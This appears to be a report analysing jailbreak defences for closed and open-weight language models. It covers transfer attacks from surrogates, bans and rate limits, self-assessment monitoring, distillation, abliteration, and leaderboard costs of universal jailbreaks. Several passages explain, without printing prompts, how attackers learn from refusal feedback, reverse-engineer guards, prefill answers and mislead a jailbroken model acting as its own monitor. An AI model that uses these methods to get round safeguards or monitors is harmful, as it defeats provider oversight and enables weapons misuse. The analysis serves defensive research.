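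In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a jailbreak rating system for the industry. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. Each of these has a close counterpart in Anthropic's draft. The overlap isn't surprising, since Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all belong to the Forum. OpenAI and Meta are also members, so the proposal could bring in developers that Anthropic didn't name as partners in its draft.

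### Transferred prompts after a patch

Patching shortens the useful life of any known attack. A classifier that recognises a prompt blocks it whether the attacker found it on a surrogate model, by querying the service or by trial and error in a chat window. Patching is therefore mostly general hardening, but it works only against attacks that resemble those the provider has seen.

No published experiment provides both figures needed to test for a transfer-specific effect. Peng and colleagues replayed prompts prepared before the patch, much as a surrogate-only attacker would use a stockpile. They did not include a second attacker who could query the patched service and adjust. Such an attacker would presumably succeed more often, as in the STACK study, so patching would reduce their success rate by a smaller proportion. The effect of patching would then look specific to transfer, but only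 because the second attacker could adapt.

An attacker who returns to the surrogate after a patch can't learn from it which new prompts will get past the new classifier, as an attacker who queries the service could. To find out, the attacker has to send the prompts to the provider, which can then add any it detects to its training data. The main advantage of the surrogate is that it doesn't change, so search methods that worked on it before the patch still work.

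Providers can run known search methods on the popular open-weight models that attackers use as surrogates, and train a classifier on the resulting prompts before anyone uses them in an attack. Peng and colleagues propose something similar, combining rapid response with stronger automated red-teaming. A classifier trained this way wouldn't catch prompts from a search method that the provider doesn't know about, or from a surrogate that an attacker has privately fine-tuned to resemble the target.

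Transferred prompts also give providers a reason to share what they find. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a progress report on sharing threats and vulnerabilities from February 2026. If one member detects a transferred prompt and shares it quickly, the others can block it before an attacker tries it on them.

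## What an attacker can learn: secrecy, query limits and account bans

Practising on a surrogate model doesn't show an attacker which defences a closed service runs or where they fail. The attacker has to learn that from what the provider publishes or from the service's replies. Providers can restrict both by saying little about their defences and by limiting how much anyone can try before the provider notices.

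### Does it help to hide a defence?

The simplest thing a developer can keep secret is whether a model has a defence at all. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much this secrecy matters for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "dog". An attack changes a picture so slightly that people don't notice, but the classifier puts it in the wrong category. As with language models, the attacker can work out the change on a surrogate.

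The researchers tested nine attacks on 181 models, some undefended and some with published defences. They used two standard image collections: CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000. The table shows how much the targets' error rate rose under attack, in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks. They tried three defended surrogates, and each row uses the one that makes matching look least important.

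| Target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate | Gain from matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.43 | 22.23 | 49.20 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.54 | 7.15 | 4.61 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.21 | 8.16 | 25.05 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.70 | 3.41 | 1.71 |

On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. The defended surrogate's degree of robustness made little difference. The exceptions to the benefit of matching were mostly weak attacks that achieved little against defended models anyway.

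Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game. The defender decides whether to defend the target, the attacker decides whether to use a defended surrogate, and the attacker's score is the share of pictures the target gets wrong. These are the scores for one of the strongest attacks, VNI-FGSM:

| Attacker's surrogate | CIFAR-10, target undefended | CIFAR-10, target defended | ImageNet, target undefended | ImageNet, target defended |
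|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

On CIFAR-10, the defender gains nothing by hiding whether its model is defended. A defended model has the lower error rate whichever surrogate the attacker picks, so the attacker can predict that the defender will use one. Both sides use defended models, and the error rate is 29.47% whether or not the defender discloses its choice.

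On ImageNet, a defender who announces a defended model will face a defended surrogate and an error rate of 36.41%. Announcing an undefended model would be far worse, at 58.16%. A defender who says nothing can do slightly better by sometimes leaving the target undefended, so that the attacker can't be sure of matching it. The best probability $q$ of doing so makes both surrogates equally useful to the attacker:

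$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.215$, and the error rate is then 36.07% with either surrogate. Secrecy therefore saves the defender 0.34 percentage points.

Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, which is true of these games, but the effect is very small.

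In the ImageNet example, disclosure hurts the defender only because defended models are less accurate on ordinary pictures. They misclassify 28.34% of pictures when nobody is attacking, compared with 24.22% for undefended models, and the game counts those mistakes too. If it counted only the extra errors that VNI-FGSM causes, defending would be the better choice against either surrogate, and disclosure would not hurt the defender. With some other attacks, disclosure would still hurt the defender slightly.

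Not knowing about a defence can hurt an attacker much more than these differences suggest, but only if the attacker guesses wrong. On CIFAR-10, attacking a defended model with an undefended surrogate roughly halves the error rate, from 29.47% to 15.68%. But an attacker can assume that the target is defended, and in the ImageNet game the best strategy is to do so about 95% of the time. Anyone attacking a commercial chatbot would surely assume the same. A provider's useful secrets are which defences it runs and how it configures them, but this study didn't measure their value.

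It is also unclear how far the results apply to language models. An image classifier gives one label for one picture, while a chat service has several layers and writes an answer, which must be useful to the attacker for the attack to succeed. The matching effect, however, fits the evidence that attacks often transfer better between similar models.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long distrusted security that depends on a secret method. In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Many people have to know a method to build and use it, so it tends to leak, and replacing it takes much longer than changing a key.

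A closed provider can follow the principle by publishing how its defences work while keeping their parameters secret. Anthropic has done roughly this with its constitutional classifiers. If attackers learn where a classifier fails, the provider can retrain it, much as a bank can issue a new key.

Retraining a classifier doesn't protect a system as well as changing a cryptographic key, though. A new key is random and has nothing in common with the old one, but a classifier retrained on the same rules and mostly the same examples will probably share many of the old one's mistakes. Cryptographers can also calculate how many guesses it takes to find a key of a given length, but there is no equivalent calculation for how many prompts it takes to find one that a classifier misses. The main model is even less like a key, because replacing its parameters means training another model.

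The strongest reason to publish is that developers are bad at judging their own defences. Circuit breakers looked nearly unbreakable until Schwinn and Geisler, and later hired red-teamers, tested them. *The Attacker Moves Second* found the same problem more widely. Stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past published protections against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. If the developers had kept those defences secret, the weaknesses would have remained, and companies might have relied on the defences for longer.

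Publishing also lets developers learn from one another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, partly so that other developers can recognise similar patterns on their own services. Such reports also give attackers some idea of what providers can detect. A provider can limit this by describing the kind of behaviour it detected but not the threshold or signal it used.

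An attacker can learn how a defence behaves without seeing its parameters. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) showed that outsiders can train a model to imitate a commercial chatbot's hidden guard fairly closely, using only the chatbot's answers. How long a guard's behaviour stays secret therefore depends on how much each reply reveals and how many replies one person can collect before the provider cuts them off.

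### What a refusal reveals

In the STACK study, the attackers who succeeded 71% of the time could see which layer had blocked each attempt, so they could work on one layer at a time. A provider can withhold that information by giving the same refusal, after the same delay, whichever layer blocked the attempt. The attacker then learns only that something in the prompt or the answer was unacceptable.

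A provider can go further and hide that it has intervened. Anthropic tried this for requests about frontier AI development when it released Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would deliberately limit its effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic mentioned the policy in a paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

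Hidden limits hinder attackers, who can't easily tell a weakened answer from the model's best and so don't know whether to change the prompt. Honest users can't tell either, so researchers may waste days on a weakened answer or publish a wrong conclusion about what the model can do. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

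Fable 5 users get a notice when a weaker model takes over. An attacker can learn from the notice that an attempt failed, but not why. Learning more takes further attempts, which a provider can limit.

### Attempts, flags and bans

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. It works best against attacks that need many queries. At 100 requests a day, for example, a search that needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days, and in that time the provider may notice the search or change its classifiers.

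Bans can stop the search altogether. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, or fails and gets flagged with probability $r$, and the provider bans the account after $k$ flags. Attempts that fail without a flag change nothing. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success before the ban is

$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{s+r}\right)^k$$

All the numbers here are invented. The table assumes that the provider flags half of all failed attempts. With a 1% success rate, $r$ is then 49.5%, and a ban after three flags gives $1 - (49.5/50.5)^3$, or 5.8%.

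| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 100 attempts, no bans | Ban after 10 flags | Ban after 3 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 63% | 18% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 99% | 63% | 26% |
| 60% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 98% |

The second row could describe someone refining a prompt against the live service. The strict ban cuts that attacker's chance of success by about nine-tenths. The last row represents a well-made transferred prompt that usually works on the first try, so the ban has almost no effect on its chance of success. Fenaux and colleagues chose to study transferred attacks because, they argue, a provider can counter query-based attacks with rate limits, while a transferred attack may need only one attempt.

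Limits on attempts therefore hinder attackers who learn by querying the target much more than those who arrive with a finished prompt. A transfer-specific defence would do the reverse. The limits also give attackers a reason to do more of their work on surrogate models.

However, few transferred prompts are as reliable as the one in the last row. The strings that Hofer and colleagues tried on GPT-5, for example, almost always failed. An attacker with prompts like these has to try many of them on the live service, and gets banned much as a query-based attacker does. Any defence that lowers the rate of transfer also makes bans more effective, because the attacker needs more attempts and gets flagged more times.

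Harmless users get flagged too. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of requests, someone who sends ten a day will collect three flags in about a month on average. A provider can let old flags expire, count only serious ones, or have a person review an account before closing it. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of the company's enforcement, mentions thresholds that trigger automated action or a review, with people handling borderline cases.

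### Reviewing conversations afterwards

Bans based on failed attempts can't catch an attacker whose first attempt works. To catch that attacker, the provider has to detect the successful conversation itself. It can do this after the answer has been sent, when its verdict no longer gives the attacker feedback.

Anthropic's newest tool for this is self-assessment, in which Claude reviews its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, published the method in October 2026. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then gives a compact assessment:

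- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- one sentence on what led to the assessment

Users never see this exchange, and it isn't added to the conversation that Claude reads later, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again. Claude has just processed it and the intermediate results are still in memory, so to review the conversation it only has to read an instruction and write a few tokens. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) puts the extra computation at under 2%, which is low enough for a provider to have its most capable model review every conversation.

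According to 凤凰网, Anthropic taught Claude to do this in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to example conversations and wrote assessments for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format, classifying the harm and any refusal correctly, and giving priority scores close to the stronger model's.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so a harmful conversation that the classifier missed doesn't count as a miss for self-assessment. 凤凰网 points out that Claude can also inherit blind spots from the model that taught it.

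Detection improved with model capability, rising from about 16% for the smallest of four model sizes to 96% for the largest, again with 1% false positives. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, self-assessment still detected those harms almost as well. This matters for jailbreaks because attackers will look for uses that the provider didn't anticipate.

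Self-assessment did poorly as a live filter. When the system blocked flagged conversations immediately, attackers still succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 79% without it. According to 凤凰网, this is because blocking shows attackers which attempts triggered the system, so they can keep rewording until one gets through. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background.

Another possible explanation for the fall from 79% to 54% is that the reviewer is the same model that the jailbreak has just persuaded to cooperate, an objection O'Shei (2026) raises in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. A separate moderation model may understand less, but the attacker's framing hasn't already worked on it. The fall fits both explanations, since attackers who can see the verdict could also learn to write prompts that mislead the reviewer. Running the same attacks with the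 verdicts hidden would show how much of the failure comes from feedback. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and checks that the model can't get past by persuasion, which seems sensible.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that monitors flagged refused requests more often than answered ones, although monitors are most needed for the answered ones. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged refused requests about 1.1 times as often as answered ones, and WildGuard, another open guard model, flagged them 1.4 times as often. The study doesn't cover Claude's self-assessment, but the 78% figure appears to include requests that Claude refused, so the rate for successful jailbreaks could be lower.

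In the same study, the monitors' false positive rates depended on which everyday prompts they were tested on. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of one collection of prompts, and the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another.

Even a true 1% would bury reviewers if every flag led to an investigation. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and passes on accounts with several high-priority flags in one day. Grouping removes most of the false alarms. Take an innocent account with 20 conversations a day. At a 1% false positive rate, it has an 18% chance of at least one flag, but only a 0.1% chance of three or more. An account with five harmful conversations has a 93% chance of at least three flags if the system detects 78% of them. (Both calculations treat errors as independent, so they understate the trouble for someone like a toxicologist.)

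Zhang and colleagues say that since June the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one case, 凤凰网 reports, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, it helped identify a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

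Providers usually have to keep data to review patterns across many requests, which some business customers don't allow. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these customers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that it flags misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Without such a system, an attacker using one of these customers' accounts could avoid the type of review that is best at catching a prompt that works on the first try.

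### Who gets an account

The harder it is to open another account, the more effective a ban is. In the earlier example, where an account is banned after three flags, the attacker with a 1% success rate has a 5.8% chance of succeeding before the ban. With 12 accounts, that chance rises to slightly more than 50%. An attacker with a 0.1% success rate would need about 116 accounts to have the same chance.

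Identity checks raise the price of each new account. Suppose an account costs an attacker $20 in fees and effort, and an identity check raises that to $500. The average cost of one success rises from about $340 to about $8,600 for the 1% attacker, and from about $20 to about $510 for someone with the transferred prompt that works 60% of the time. Both pay 25 times as much, but the second attacker may still find $510 trivial. The check may deter that attacker more by linking a real name to the harmful request, unless the documents are stolen or fake.

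With vetted access, a provider offers stronger capabilities or fewer safeguards to people it has reason to trust, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do, instead of trying to keep bad users out of a service open to everyone. The provider can then use stricter classifiers for everyone else, because legitimate experts have another way to get the help they need. A surrogate model doesn't help an attacker pass the vetting, because the provider is deciding whether to trust a person.

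The vetting has to be good, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations.

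Outside vendors had vetted these contractors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admits that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker that the company plans for. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging, so Anthropic lacked the records it would normally use to find out whether anyone had misused the access.

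Those contractors would have needed a jailbreak only to overcome the model's own refusals, because their access had no classifiers. That is much closer to what an attacker practises on a downloaded surrogate. A provider that gives someone unfiltered access should therefore log and review their conversations more carefully than an ordinary user's.

### Keeping surrogates from becoming copies

A competitor can copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The copy may also be a better surrogate for developing attacks, because this training can make it represent text more like the target does. If the copy's developer releases it as an open-weight model, any attacker can practise on it.

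Providers use several of the same tools against distillation and jailbreaks. Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model also applies to requests flagged as distillation, so anyone collecting answers gets worse training material. Rate limits make it slower to collect a large set of answers. Self-assessment has flagged users who were trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, which would be more useful for training than the final answers alone. Anthropic's September misuse report has a chapter on illicit distillation, and the only case in the report that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was a distillation case. The report covers only activity that Anthropic noticed and chose to publish.

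These measures are mainly meant to stop attackers from copying a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of high-risk skills such as coding, cyberattacks and biology. An attack that made a surrogate resemble Claude more closely without improving those skills would not count, so monitoring tuned to this definition could miss it.

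Limiting distillation is one of the few measures that should reduce how well attacks transfer from open-weight models. It may keep outsiders from building a close match to the closed model to practise on, though it doesn't make the closed model harder to attack directly. How much protection it gives is unknown, because the evidence on similarity is mixed and no published study tests whether attacks on a recent closed model work better when the surrogate was trained on that model's answers. A provider can ban the account that collected the answers, but open-weight models already trained on them will stay available.

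## Whether closed deployment keeps a lasting advantage over open models

Most of the defences described so far work only because the provider runs the model on its own servers. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without the provider's classifiers, and an account ban can't stop them. Closed deployment therefore starts with an advantage, but some providers make very little use of it, and open-weight models are now good enough that an attacker may not need a closed one.

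### What control over access allows

| After release | Provider that controls access | Developer of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking requests and answers | Runs classifiers on every request | Can publish a guard model, which users are free to skip |
| Fixing a weakness | Updates the one service that everyone uses | Can publish a better version, while old copies keep working |
| Stopping a user | Closes the account | Has no account to close |
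| Withdrawing the model | Switches it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 | Can take down the download page, but not the copies |

These powers matter most after something goes wrong. According to Gleave, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. A developer that sells API access to its open-weight models has the same powers over that API, but they do little against a determined attacker, who can run the same model elsewhere.

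A closed provider can also lose part of its advantage, for instance by letting customers fine-tune its models. For *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which customers could fine-tune through an API that limited the training data. FAR.AI found weaknesses in all three and in an open-weight DeepSeek model, and GPT-4o gave detailed harmful instructions. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a closed provider can tighten those limits or stop offering fine-tuning.

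### What an open release can't prevent

Running an open model without filters takes no skill, and removing the model's own refusals takes slightly more work. A user can fine-tune the model to comply, or delete the refusal direction from its parameters, a method known as abliteration. Only one person has to do this, because others can download the edited copy. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, treats abliteration as a central problem with open-weight models.

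An open release therefore needs protection that survives changes to the parameters, called tamper resistance. Methods applied after the main training have a poor record. Nobody has independently confirmed that any of them can resist more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning (see the discussion of circuit breakers).

Filtering the training data is more promising because the model never learns the knowledge an attacker would try to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In the researchers' own tests, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

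Computing power wouldn't stop an attacker from going further. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 300 million tokens would need about

$$6 \times (6.9\times10^{9}) \times (3\times10^{8}) \approx 1.2\times10^{19}$$

operations, which a single data-centre GPU can do in less than a day. The harder part is finding hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text and knowing which of it is correct. An attacker with good documents can also skip the training and put them in the prompt.

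Filtering training data suits subjects that a model can do without. Few users need detailed knowledge of how to make pathogens more dangerous, but finding software flaws draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has still tried filtering out cyber-related material. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed this material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding skills. Moonshot announced this in October, before publishing the weights, and said it didn't want an open release to push the frontier of cyber capability.

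A good programmer can learn to find vulnerabilities fairly quickly, and the same may be true of a model that is good at programming. Fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro on security material and measuring how soon it regains the skill would show how much protection the filtering gives.

### Two open models under test

FAR.AI tested the refusals of two leading open-weight models in 2026, and both failed almost completely.

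Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. It refused every harmful request they made directly, on subjects including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. They then tried three kinds of jailbreak, none requiring much expertise, and got success rates of 98% to 100% in every domain. One was a prompt posted on social media to defeat an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model every time and took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

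Struppek and colleagues present this as a risk of open release, but they ran the whole test through DeepSeek's own API. DeepSeek could have blocked that exact prompt there, and its new model had gone through a full round of training since the prompt became public. The failure therefore reflects DeepSeek's low investment in safeguards as much as it reflects the risks of open weights.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) found the same pattern in Moonshot's new model. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time. A closed provider can refuse to accept a half-written answer from a user, but the developer of a downloaded model can't, because whoever runs the model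 controls all the text it continues.

The 99.4% figure measures willingness to help. If Moonshot's filtering worked, some of the help with cyberattacks should be worse than an unfiltered model would give. The test defeated only the refusal training, which is a separate protection from filtering.

### Closed models that cost under $300 to break

FAR.AI has also shown that keeping a model closed guarantees very little. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) compared four companies' closed flagship models, each accessed through its developer's API.

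They broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and recombined them into 1,500 new attacks. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The target was a set of 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they used three rounds:

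1. Each attack faced 8 requests per domain and went on if it worked on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain, again with a pass mark of half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests, and counted as universal jailbreaks if they worked on at least three quarters, which is 54.

An attack could be universal in one domain and useless in the others.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
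|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The cost estimate assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, tries random attacks one by one, and stops at the first that proves universal. It is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of attempts per attack and the number of attacks tried. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, so an attacker would try about 16 on average to find one. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average would be about 56. Timm and colleagues raise the estimate when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because they then reflect fewer separate weaknesses.

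The $14,200 figure for the two best models is a lower bound on the cost of breaking them. Because no attack succeeded, Timm and colleagues calculated the lowest cost consistent with that many failures at 95% confidence. They report the same figure for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where they also found no universal jailbreak. The bound would rise if FAR.AI ran more tests and still found nothing. The true cost for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could be far higher, and it could differ greatly between the two.

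FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less careful than the technical report. It describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, which doesn't fit the report's result for biology. It also puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24, but the report's main estimate is $206.

Grading errors probably made the weak models look better than they were. Against 600 human-labelled answers, the automatic graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the other answers as jailbreaks. The researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

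The bigger limitation for transferred attacks is that FAR.AI excluded every method that searches against a model, whether through its answers or its internals, so nobody optimised a suffix on a surrogate or adjusted a prompt after a refusal. The two strong models withstood recombined public techniques, but the leaderboard doesn't test them against an attacker who has spent months working on a downloaded model. The results do fit the asymmetry seen in other studies. The red-teamer found 385 attacks that were universal on Grok 4.5, and none of them was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

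A newer model isn't always safer either. FAR.AI had tested Grok 4.3 a few weeks earlier and found ten expert-chosen attacks that were universal in biology. None of them worked on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. They argue that every weakness they found belongs to a known type, and that other companies already use public methods to deal with it. If so, the hundredfold spread in attack cost comes from how much each company chose to spend on safeguards. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok next, so how much the well-defended models protect everyone else depends largely on which sufficiently capable model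 is cheapest to attack.

### Gray Swan's results for newer models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* leaderboard has results for models released in November 2026, and its first edition is already one model generation out of date. Two of its benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The last column is calculated from the chemical weapons figure, assuming that attempts are independent.

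| Closed model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance of one chemical break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | About 49 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | About 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | About 12 |

A break here is one harmful answer, which is much less than a universal jailbreak. If the provider bans users after a few serious flags, an account that needed 49 attempts to get help with chemical weapons would probably attract the provider's attention before it succeeded. An attacker who needed only 12 attempts would have better odds.

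Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymised models. In the one that ended on 27 November, OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%, which belongs to a family that Nvidia publishes as open weights. This 38-fold difference between two models doesn't show how closed and open models compare in general, because closed models' results vary widely on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

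### How long safeguards hold against government testers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

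*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies, describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, about the same factor. The improvement was uneven. For example, the talk compares 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

A safeguard that an expert can break in seven hours, one long working day, wouldn't keep a well-funded group out for long by itself. The provider's response matters as much, because without a patch the group could keep using the attack for months.

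Around the same time, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if given ten attempts. Both sets of figures predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues, who have tested such systems in other work, think the best models now have much more robust safeguards than their predecessors did, though still imperfect ones.

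CAISI, the US government centre that reviewed Fable 5's safeguards, also worked with AISI to evaluate Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Their evaluation, published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits as an agent, so an attacker seeking that kind of help had few safeguards to overcome.

### Reasons to expect the advantage to last

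The AISI figures suggest that providers can improve their safeguards by spending on them. Davies found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks, and attributes the gains to engineering. A company that keeps spending should therefore keep getting better safeguards, whatever happens to the underlying models, but it can't rely on greater capability alone to make a model resistant to jailbreaks.

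The private layers of a closed service should also become less like anything an attacker can download. Each time a provider retrains a classifier on jailbreaks from its own traffic, the classifier learns from data that no surrogate has seen. Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring a model's hidden reasoning, the text it generates before answering. An attacker can use a jailbreak to tell the model to disguise its answer, but the reasoning may still be in plain language. As with activation probes, an attacker who practises on a surrogate gets only a rough idea of what such a monitor will catch.

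### Reasons to expect it to shrink

Surrogates may get closer to their targets as developers train open-weight models on closed models' answers, which limits on distillation can only slow down.

Automated attackers are a larger worry. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, about 6% of random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of those chosen by an expert red-teamer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert mainly contributed knowledge of which techniques tend to work, which an AI agent could presumably learn from public results. FAR.AI left out adaptive searches, which cost more but can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, according to Timm and colleagues. Such a search also leaves a record of its queries, unless the attacker runs it on a surrogate model and hopes that the results transfer.

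Theft would immediately end the advantage for the stolen model. RAND, a US research organisation, says that access to a model's weights gives a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse it. A thief could fine-tune away the refusals and run the model without classifiers, as with any open-weight model. The thief would also have an exact copy on which to develop attacks against the live service, at least until the provider replaced the model. The service's external classifiers would still be an obstacle, unless the thief had stolen those too.

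### Using the open model directly

The most serious challenge to closed deployment is that an attacker has no reason to transfer a jailbreak to a closed model if an open-weight model can already do what they want. Whether closed deployment keeps its advantage therefore depends on how far behind open models are.

Open models are a few months behind closed models in cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run, and that AISI warned that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. The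 Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that no lab can enforce a guardrail on GLM-5.2 now that its weights are public.

A closed model's safeguards can protect people from a new type of attack only until an open model can carry it out. If a closed model released in January is the first capable of the attack, and an open model can do the same by June, even perfect safeguards on the closed model protect people from it for five months at most. But by June, the provider will probably have released a more capable model, and its safeguards will matter for any attacks that it is the first to make possible.

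It is also hard for safeguards to hold throughout a lag of several months. AISI's experts needed hours to break safeguards, and someone could find a new jailbreak at any time during the lag. A provider can hope to hold out for most of it only if it keeps patching jailbreaks and banning accounts.

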